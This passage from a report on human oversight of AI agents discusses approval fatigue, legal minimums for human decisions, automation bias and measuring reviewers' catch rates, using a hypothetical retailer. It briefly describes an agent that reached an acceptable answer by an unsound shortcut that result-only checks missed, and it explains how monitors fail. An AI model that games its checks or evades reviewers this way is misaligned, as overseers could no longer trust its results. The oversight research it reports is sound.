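The best data on this come from software development, where agents have been in wide use the longest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's products. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Part of the increase may come from users changing a default setting they disliked, since Claude Code originally required approval for every action.

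Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Among its own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is some of the better evidence for earned promotion, because people relaxed their oversight as results improved. But Anthropic judged success with its own model and benefits commercially when customers let its agents do more.

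Outside data only partly support Anthropic's report that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), which examined real users' sessions with coding agents, found that agents stopped much less often than that, and that users interrupted or pushed back after 50.2% of prompts. A company that removes checks shouldn't count on the AI to ask for help instead.

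The retailer can borrow even less from the rise in interruptions, because nobody can interrupt a reply that a customer has already received.

By the summer of 2026, many users had gone further. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented, which suggests people give more thought to a whole plan than to its individual steps. The retailer might therefore make better use of its reviewers by having them approve the AI's plan for a product recall than by showing them every reply about it.

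In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, so new users no longer approve each action unless they choose to. Anthropic says the health company Garner Health has set the same default for all 550 of its employees, and the payroll company Gusto adopted it because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. These are a vendor's examples of satisfied customers, and they differ from promotion because the companies replaced one control with another without waiting for each team's agent to build up a record.

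For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 developers, mostly in the United States. Of these, 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review requests less closely, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. Developers working on safety-critical systems approved most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

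Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. If the retailer's reviewers behaved the same way, how much checking a refund got would depend more on who was on duty than on the refund. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most probably couldn't have produced a track record.

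Approval can therefore become a formality while the official tier stays the same. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent in this position has, in practice, the autonomy of the next tier up. If the retailer's reviewers spend five seconds on a three-minute check, the retailer has already given its AI that autonomy without evidence or a signature, and it is still paying for 50 hours of review a day.

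## The case for keeping human decisions regardless of the record

Even if the retailer's AI handled 90,000 complaints and nobody found an error, there would be three reasons to leave some decisions to people:

- **Fairness:** the retailer owes a customer who loses out someone who can listen to their reasons and answer for the outcome.
- **Irreversibility:** nobody can undo some harms, so demoting the AI afterwards comes too late.
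- **Law:** some rules require human involvement however accurate the system is.

Each of these could justify a floor, meaning a minimum of human involvement that stays in place however good the track record is. The floor can be a requirement that a person approve a decision before it takes effect, or a right to have a person reconsider it afterwards.

### Someone to hear reasons and answer for the outcome

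An AI might wrongly mark a customer as a refund abuser because she returned six pairs of shoes in a year. A medical condition kept changing the size of her feet, but her order history doesn't show that. Even if the AI is right about 99.9% of customers, its accuracy doesn't help her. She needs a person to hear her explanation, decide whether it changes the result, and take responsibility for the decision.

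A customer has a reasonable claim to an explanation from an employee even if the AI's decision was right. A teacher who fails a student owes the student an explanation, even when the mark is accurate. An employee with enough authority can also make an exception, or ask for a change to a rule that treats customers like her badly.

An AI can read her explanation too, perhaps more patiently than an employee near the end of a shift, and some customers would prefer a quick, correct answer from a machine. This weakens the argument about being heard, but it is harder to make an AI answerable for a decision, because it can't pay compensation or lose its job.

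However, a company can answer for a decision that none of its employees approved. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt for its chatbot's mistake. Similarly, Raymond Chan of the HKMA said of banks' internal controls that the HKMA would never accept the excuse that a machine had caused the problem (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026). Answerability therefore requires a named person with the power to put things right, but that person doesn't have to approve every case.

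### Appeal after a decision or approval before it

An appeal can give customers a better hearing than pre-approval does. A reviewer who approves a refusal in advance sees only the file, but on appeal the customer can explain their side. Reviewers also spend time only on disputed decisions.

The weakness is that an appeal helps only the people who make one. It corrects more wrong decisions than pre-approval does when

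share of wronged customers who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed > catch rate

Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 100 refunds. If reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes before the refusals go out, 60 customers get their money. If the retailer relies on appeals instead, and only 25 of the 100 customers appeal with a 90% success rate, about 22 get their money. If 80 appealed, 72 would get it, which is more than under pre-approval. The retailer can increase the number of appeals by putting a one-click appeal in every refusal.

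Customers also need to know what they are appealing against. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice considered what companies must explain about automated decisions. According to Legiscope's *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making*, the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, and handing over a complex algorithm isn't enough. Telling the shoe customer "you returned six items this year" would give her something specific to dispute, whereas "our system declined your request" would not.

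An appeal is probably enough for a single refused refund, since the retailer can pay a week later with little harm done. It is less suitable for a block on all future refunds, because a customer may not discover the block for months and can lose money several times before anyone hears her appeal. A person should decide whether to impose such a block.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Sampling, compensation and demotion don't help a customer who asks whether a cracked heater is safe, receives a wrong "yes" and has a fire that night. The auditor might find the reply the next morning, but demoting the AI would protect only later customers.

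Irreversibility alone can't justify a floor, because the retailer can't unsend even an e-mail about a parcel. The argument works only when the harm is also severe, such as injury or the loss of a home.

People make irreversible mistakes too. If the AI wrongly calls a product safe in one case in 1,000, and a reviewer working alone would do so in five cases in 1,000, replacing the AI with the reviewer would put more customers in danger. The retailer should instead require both to agree before it tells anyone that a product is safe. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in five cases in a million. The real figure would be higher, because the same misleading photo can fool both, and a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may accept it without checking.

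Waiting for approval can also cause harm. If the heater complaint arrives at 6 p.m., the customer shouldn't have to wait until morning to be told to unplug it. The AI could send a fixed warning at once, since a mistaken warning usually does little harm. A person would still approve any reply that says the heater is safe to use.

### The EU's limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule at issue in *SCHUFA*, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains that EU data protection authorities read this as a general prohibition. People therefore don't have to object before it protects them.

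According to Secure Privacy's *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making guide*, a company may automate a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, national law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on contract or consent, Article 22 still entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

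The prohibition applies only to automated steps that are decisions. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* defines a decision as a choice between at least two alternatives that has an effect in the outside world. Even a simple if-then rule can produce one. A case note or an unsent draft would not usually qualify, but a score can, as in *SCHUFA*. Refusing a refund is a decision, but a single refusal is probably too minor for Article 22.

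The retailer must take more care with injury complaints because they contain health data. Secure Privacy explains that an automated decision using such data needs both one of the three exceptions and a separate legal condition, and that explicit consent is usually the only practical route. A customer who reports a burn has not consented to an AI settling the claim. If the settlement is large enough to be significant, the simplest way to comply is to have a person decide the claim.

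### The UK's change from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decision-making, with effect from 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the result as a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards instead of a general prohibition.

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A company may now make many significant decisions this way if it provides the safeguards in Part 5 of the Act, *Data protection and privacy*. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. For most decisions, UK law therefore requires something close to an appeal rather than approval in advance. Stricter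 limits remain for significant decisions that use health data or other especially sensitive information.

The minister responsible can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The legal minimum can therefore change even when the AI and what customers deserve have not, so the retailer shouldn't treat the law as a substitute for the other two grounds.

The UK regulator's guidance on automated decisions is still unsettled. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that the final version was due that summer, and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, was unlikely to take effect until 2027. By November the regulator had become the Information Commission, but ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still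 listed the guidance as forthcoming. Companies probably have to work from the draft for now.

### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, because it regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

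- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

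These duties require that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve every output. Exception review could meet them if the reviewers had the right training and powers. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Canada's directive goes further and requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels.

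An amending law postponed the duties for the Act's listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 22 applies in the meantime, and Legiscope notes that its obligations add to those in the AI Act.

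At the retailer, the delay affects the packers, not the customers. If managers in the EU use an AI to evaluate packers from the case notes, the oversight duties for that system begin in December 2027.

### Hong Kong's early stage

The HKMA's 2024 circular on customer-facing generative AI comes closest to the retailer's situation, but its call for human control of decisions applies only during "the early stage" of deployment, so it doesn't set a permanent minimum for human oversight.

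It is unclear whether the early stage the HKMA refers to is each bank's first months with a new system or the period when the whole industry is new to the technology. The circular describes adoption across the banking sector as being "at an early stage", as does the HKMA's *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data* (2024), which covered 28 retail institutions and counted only two uses of generative AI for drafting customer responses. Under the industry-wide reading, a bank launching its first chatbot in 2030 might claim that the early stage had ended years before. But the aim of ensuring accurate outputs fits the bank-by-bank reading better, because each new system needs its own validation.

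The right to opt out of generative AI is also tied to the early stage. If a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should give customers a channel to request a review of the AI's decision, though the HKMA also accepts other measures with the same effect. The circular doesn't make clear whether that channel must remain open later. Its requirement that the board and senior management stay accountable for all decisions made with generative AI has no such time limit.

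The HKMA issued broader guidance in October 2026. The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking* reports that the guidance calls for clear ownership and human oversight throughout the life of an AI system. The new principles replace a set from 2019, and the article mentions no change to the 2024 circular. The oversight duty lasts as long as the system does, but a bank could meet it by monitoring the system and being ready to intervene.

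### Approvers in name only

If the law requires human involvement, a company can't satisfy Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on everything. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidelines under which oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how much people are involved and at what stage.

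UK employers seem to have made this mistake often. The ICO spoke to 30 of them about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as support for human decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, but the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator's conclusion that many employers were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". These employers may have lacked the required safeguards because they believed a person was deciding, though evidence from 30 employers can't establish how common the problem is nationally.

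Checking a sample later doesn't solve the problem either. The ICO said in its advertising report that meaningful oversight requires more than reviewing a campaign's results afterwards, as Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026) explains. The same reasoning would apply to the retailer, because an auditor who reads 2% of last week's refusals has played no part in the other 98%.

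Approval in name only also fails the fairness test, since nobody has considered the customer's reasons. The retailer would do better to admit that a decision is automated and provide a good appeal. Where it does require approval, it should give reviewers the original evidence, enough time, and permission to disagree without asking a manager. It would take experiments on reviewers to find out whether they then notice the AI's mistakes.

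### Whether a floor wastes reviewers' attention

A floor that covers too much can make customers less safe, because reviewers have less time for each case. Suppose the retailer has ten hours of reviewers' time a day for work that must always involve a person. If every reply about policy, money or safety needs approval, reviewers have 600 to read and one minute for each. If the floor covers only the 30 safety replies and ten appeals, each gets 15 minutes, including the reply to the customer with the cracked heater.

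Julia Leung, who heads Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, considers it unrealistic for people to review every intermediate step an AI agent takes (The Standard, *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption*, 2026). She instead wants to preserve human accountability and oversight throughout the workflow.

Defenders of floors can accept all of this and still keep them. The three grounds apply only where someone could lose something important, which is a small part of the work, so they don't require a person to approve case notes or parcel updates. The retailer can also limit the number of floor cases per reviewer, and hire more people or delay less urgent decisions when complaints exceed that limit. Without it, a product recall that brought in 300 safety complaints in a day could cut the time for each to two minutes just when the danger is greatest.

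### Floors in the complaints process

The table assumes that the retailer keeps its software limits. The legal entries apply if the retailer serves customers or employs staff in the places named. "No floor" means that a good enough record could move the work to the lightest tier, though it doesn't have to start there.

| Work | Floor | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket, write the case note, draft the reply | No floor | These steps decide nothing by themselves |
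| Reply about a parcel's location | No floor, except for medicines and similar goods | A delay is usually a minor harm |
| Issue a refund of up to $100 | No floor | The customer gets the money, and the retailer bears any loss |
| Refuse a refund | Appeal to a person who can reverse the refusal | Fairness |
| Block a customer from all refunds | A person decides before the block takes effect | Fairness, and possibly EU or UK law |
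| Tell a customer that a product is safe | Pre-approval, though the AI may send a fixed warning at once | Irreversibility |
| Settle an injury claim | A person decides | Fairness, and EU or UK limits on using health data if the effect is significant |
| Publish a change to the help article | Pre-approval for safety advice only | Irreversibility |
| Evaluate packers from the case notes | A person decides, after hearing from the packer | Fairness, Article 22 if the effect is significant, and the AI Act's oversight duties from December 2027 |

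The original six steps don't separate paying a refund from refusing one. A customer who receives $60 has nothing to contest, but one who is refused may have evidence that the AI never saw. The retailer could therefore reduce the checks on payments if the AI's record is good, while permanently keeping the appeal against refusals.

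## Whether review logs measure the AI or its reviewers

If the retailer wants to reduce its checks on refund payments, most of its evidence will come from the review log, which records what reviewers approved, changed or rejected. A low correction rate in the log could mean that the AI rarely makes mistakes, or that reviewers rarely notice them.

Many companies depend on this kind of evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

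### How the catch rate changes the log

Suppose the AI gets 2% of its 1,000 daily cases wrong. The number of corrections then depends on how carefully people read.

| | Attentive reviewers | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 20 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| Corrections in the log | 18 | 6 |
| Correction rate | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Errors that get past review | 2 | 14 |

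If the retailer's reviewers slowly become less attentive, the correction rate falls by two-thirds and seven times as many errors get past review, even though the AI has not changed. Under a promotion rule based on a falling correction rate, the lower rate would count as progress.

Unnecessary changes inflate the number of corrections in the log. If the inattentive reviewers also rewrite 1% of the correct replies because they dislike the tone, they add about ten corrections a day. The total rises to 16, almost as many as attentive reviewers make, but 14 errors still get through.

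The number of unused drafts is also a poor measure of errors. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the replies to patients that their software drafted. But the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, so an unused draft often had nothing wrong with it. The retailer could ask reviewers to choose a reason for each change, such as style, a wrong fact or a wrong amount, and count only the changes that fix an error.

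### Estimating the error rate with seeded errors

To measure the catch rate, the retailer needs cases where it already knows the AI's answer is wrong. It could copy 100 closed complaints, put a mistake in each reply, and mix them into the normal queue over a month. Software would have to keep these replies from being sent even if a reviewer approved them.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of the 100. If their correction rate on real cases is 0.6%, and every correction fixes a real error, then:

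estimated error rate = correction rate ÷ catch rate = 0.6% ÷ 0.30 = 2%

This estimate is rough. With 30 of 100 seeded errors caught, a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 22% to 40%, which puts the error rate between 1.5% and 2.7%. If the retailer seeded 400 errors and reviewers caught 120, the error rate range would narrow to between 1.7% and 2.3%. Both ranges assume that the retailer knows the correction rate well, but one day with six corrections is too little data for that. Chance could easily produce three the next day and ten the day after. A month with 180 corrections in 30,000 cases is a much better basis for estimating the rate.

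The calculation also assumes that seeded errors are as easy to spot as real ones. If reviewers catch 30% of the seeded errors but only 15% of the AI's own, the true error rate is 4%, and a larger test would not reveal the difference in catch rates. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. All the systems missed the same seven, and in each of those Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak adds that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

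People may have the same trouble with omissions. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, missing information may be especially hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The retailer's seeded errors should therefore include replies that leave something out, such as the return deadline. The retailer can also reuse real mistakes it found earlier, but these may be easier to spot than the ones it has never found, since somebody noticed them.

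One overall catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Reviewers might catch 60% of wrong refund amounts and 10% of missing deadlines, so the retailer should seed each kind of error separately. Reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully, which is good for customers, but their catch rate could drop again if the tests stop, so the retailer has to keep seeding errors.

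### Experiments on people checking AI output

Researchers first described automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, in aviation, and later measured it in medical experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

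| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating in fewer than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because no real AI was involved.

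In the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The effect of reading a wrong recommendation may have been larger, since half the second group's cases had sound advice and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

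Checking figures in company reports is closer to the retailer's work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of such a task. Participants compared suggested figures for a company's carbon dioxide emissions with tables in its reports. In some versions, anyone who marked a suggestion as wrong also had to supply the correct figure. Participants in those versions engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who had been sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier found more of the errors than those who liked automation. The design of the retailer's approval screen can therefore change the correction rate. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a paragraph of explanation, reviewers will probably reject less.

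People who oversee AI agents have similar difficulties. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a silent defect, a mistake with no obvious sign. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not detect them. A reviewer at the retailer would do much the same by checking a reply's spelling and politeness but not the delivery record.

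*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments that AI agents and a person ran together. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that specialist agents introduced. These percentages don't depend only on how well the person caught errors, because other agents also found errors and may have fixed some before the person could notice them.

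Review can work much better than this. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, clinicians reviewing a note of their own appointment may remember what happened, whereas the retailer's reviewers know only what is in the file. The same paper describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, compared with the three minutes the retailer allows for a whole case.

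The retailer can't use any of these figures as its own catch rate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Errors were also far more common in the medical experiments, at 30% of the later mammograms and half the cases with flawed advice. A retail reviewer reading 160 cases a day would see about three errors.

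Reviewers who rarely meet an error may look for errors less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that could look up facts in another AI's draft. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. When told the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The test did not directly measure how people behave. If people behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, and the correction rate will exaggerate the improvement.

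### What improved reviewers' results

Some evidence supports warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating supplied by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't establish which helped.

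Helping reviewers with the evidence itself also looks useful. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking requests for a court to rule against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each legal requirement by over 25%. They were checking legal files rather than an AI's decisions, but the retailer's reviewers also have to compare claims with documents.

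Several plausible improvements helped less. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, so a retailer that judged the screen by speed or reviewers' opinions would have overrated it.

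The benefit of prompts that make people stop and think is also uncertain. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several in a writing task. People who received a prompt about assumptions missed the fewest errors in faulty AI output, and those who received a "what if" prompt missed the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that either prompt was better or worse than none.

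Hiding the AI's answer can reduce people's reliance on it, but can also make them less accurate when the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Another version, in which people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer, did not produce the same sign of overreliance. But when the AI was right, people's accuracy was 25.1 points lower than with the first kind of help. The retailer could try hiding the AI's answer from one team of reviewers, then compare the catch rates for seeded errors and the number of correct replies that reviewers wrongly change.

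### Testing whether approvals are real

In the Agent Reliability Profile, the draft standard for financial firms, Hsu and colleagues require anyone claiming pre-approval to show that reviewers take time over approvals, sometimes edit a proposal and sometimes reject one. If the logs show that reviewers consistently accept proposals by reflex, the deployment moves from T2 to T3, roughly from pre-approval to exception review, whatever the software settings require. The draft lists possible indicators that "may be important to consider" but sets no thresholds for them. The next table applies four of these indicators to the retailer.

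| Indicator | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Most approvals take less time than reading the reply | The reply is a fixed template that the reviewer knows |
| Edit rate | Reviewers change almost nothing for weeks | The replies are good |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers reject nothing | The AI proposes no wrong refunds |
| Seeded errors caught | Most of the seeded errors get through | The seeded errors were unusually hard |

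Approval time is easy to measure and can expose the worst cases. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word reply takes about 38 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it in five seconds hasn't read it. A long approval time is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have left the screen open while doing something else. The retailer should look at how the times are spread, since an average of 60 seconds could come from 90 approvals of five seconds and ten of over nine minutes.

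Low rates of edits and rejections, like a low correction rate, could mean either that the AI is good or that reviewers aren't reading carefully. A team that reads everything could fail a strict test of edit rates because its AI is excellent, and reviewers who knew about the test could pass by making occasional trivial edits. Seeded errors are the only one of the four indicators with a known right answer.

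Reclassifying a process as T3 doesn't add the safeguards that T3 needs. A retailer that designed its process for pre-approval may have no flags for injuries or missing tracking data, because it expected a person to read every case. If nobody is actually reading the cases, the process has neither effective pre-approval nor effective exception review, and the retailer has to restore pre-approval or build exception review.

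Companies can also mistake familiarity with an AI for evidence that it is reliable. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat of Cognizant says the IT company wants to delegate more to its agents as it trusts them more. The article gives no measure of that trust. The analyst Fern Halper distinguishes people who reason about the work from people who review outputs and click "approved", but both could leave the same record of approvals.

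### Correct results from the wrong method

Reviewers can also miss a fault because the result is correct. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task required an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had worked.

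The retailer could have a similar case. A customer complains that a parcel came late, and the AI mistakenly reads the tracking record for the customer's other order, which was also late. It pays the correct refund, the reviewer approves it, and it goes into the log as a success. The next customer's other order came on time, so the same mistake leads the AI to wrongly refuse a refund. A reviewer can notice the mistake only if the screen shows which order the AI looked up.

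Passi and Singh argue that putting a person into a process doesn't by itself create oversight. The person needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and be able to control it and intervene in time. Passi and Singh criticise builders for concentrating on intervention, for example by adding a pause button without giving users enough information to know when to press it. People who are formally responsible but can't in practice prevent a failure may be blamed for it.

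Showing reviewers every message doesn't solve the problem either. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. Passi and Singh recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and that employers give overseers time, training and the authority to stop the work.

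The evidence comes mainly from close observation in one laboratory. It shows that agents can reach an acceptable answer by an unacceptable route, and that checking only the answer can miss this. It doesn't measure how often either happens, and scientists checking an analysis have different aims from reviewers checking refunds. Still, an approval log that records only final answers wouldn't show unacceptable routes either.

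### Evidence from outside the review log

The retailer has other sources of evidence, which don't depend on whether a reviewer noticed an error before approving it.

| Signal | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the outcome | Those that hurt a customer who notices and objects | Overpayments, faults in internal records, and harm to customers who give up |
| Reopened cases | Problems that the first reply didn't solve | Wrong answers that the customer believed |
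| Reversed refunds | Payments that staff later found to be wrong | Wrong refusals, and wrong payments that nobody looked at again |
| Independent audits | Any error in the sampled cases that the records can expose | Rare errors outside the sample, and errors that match a false record |
| AI graders | Errors that software can detect, across every case | Errors that the grader lacks the information or ability to recognise |

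Internal errors rarely produce complaints because the customer doesn't see them. If the AI wrongly writes in a case note that a customer was rude, the customer may get slower service for a year without learning why. An employee who finds a wrong note may correct it without reporting it. Even when a false note leads to a wrong refusal, the customer complains about the refusal, and the retailer may never trace it to the note. Customers also have little reason to report a mistake in their favour.

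Suppose the inattentive reviewers miss 14 errors each day: five in case notes, four that overpay customers and five that leave customers visibly worse off. If customers complain about two of the last five, the retailer hears about one error in seven. Complaints are still useful because they can reveal serious harm and facts that were never in the file, but a low number of complaints is weak evidence of a low error rate.

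Customer ratings can improve even when problems are not solved any better. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, with service staff who handled returns, refunds and similar problems by chat. They randomly gave some staff an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution, which staff could use, edit or ignore. On average, these staff worked faster and received higher ratings, but how often customers returned with the same issue within three days did not change significantly.

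Managers who looked only at ratings would have concluded that the service was solving more problems. The averages also hid a decline among the best staff, whose ratings fell and whose customers came back more often. The three-day measure can miss errors too. If the AI wrongly promises a refund within ten days, the customer has no reason to return on day three. The retailer should match the measurement period to the time promised, and count a new ticket about the same order as a reopened case even if the customer files it under another heading.

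An independent audit can find errors that nobody has reported. Auditors should work out the right answer from the original ticket and the order and delivery records before they see the AI's proposal, because it can influence them as it does reviewers. They should also check the case note and the data the AI used, which would expose a refund that was correct but based on the wrong order.

An audit gives a second estimate of the catch rate, based on real errors. Suppose reviewers correct 180 cases in a month of 30,000, and auditors then check a random 1,000 of the approved cases and find 14 wrong. That suggests about 417 errors among all 29,820 approved cases, so reviewers caught 180 of about 597 errors, or 30%. If they caught 60% of the seeded errors, those errors were probably too easy to spot. At three minutes a case, the audit would take 50 hours, the same time reviewers spend on one day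 of pre-approval. Auditors miss errors too, so the true catch rate may be lower than 30%.

AI graders can check far more cases than auditors, but some catch far more errors than others. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they missed partly different errors. Litvak didn't count false alarms, though, and combining graders could produce many more of them. Graders are also limited by the information they receive. One that reads only the reply can't detect that a parcel never arrived, and one that relies on a false case note may approve the mistake of the AI that wrote it. The retailer can measure the grader's catch rate with seeded errors, as it does for people.

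A grader may never detect some kinds of error, even if it detects others well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing AI flags alone, and 25 reached it by combining the flags with ordinary review. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it still could not detect some types of error. These results come from a model rather than real payments. For the retailer, they mean that people should keep checking a random sample of cases that no grader has flagged.

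## How much error-free operation justifies a lower tier

Suppose reviewers have checked every case for a month and found no severe errors, such as a refund to the wrong person or a reply that discloses another customer's address. The AI may still average one such error per 50,000 cases without having made one that month. The retailer can use the month's results to estimate how high the error rate could plausibly be, but not to determine the true rate.

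### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a severe error in any one case. Assume that p is the same for every case and that the cases are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. The chance that n cases in a row are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The retailer can look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

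n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

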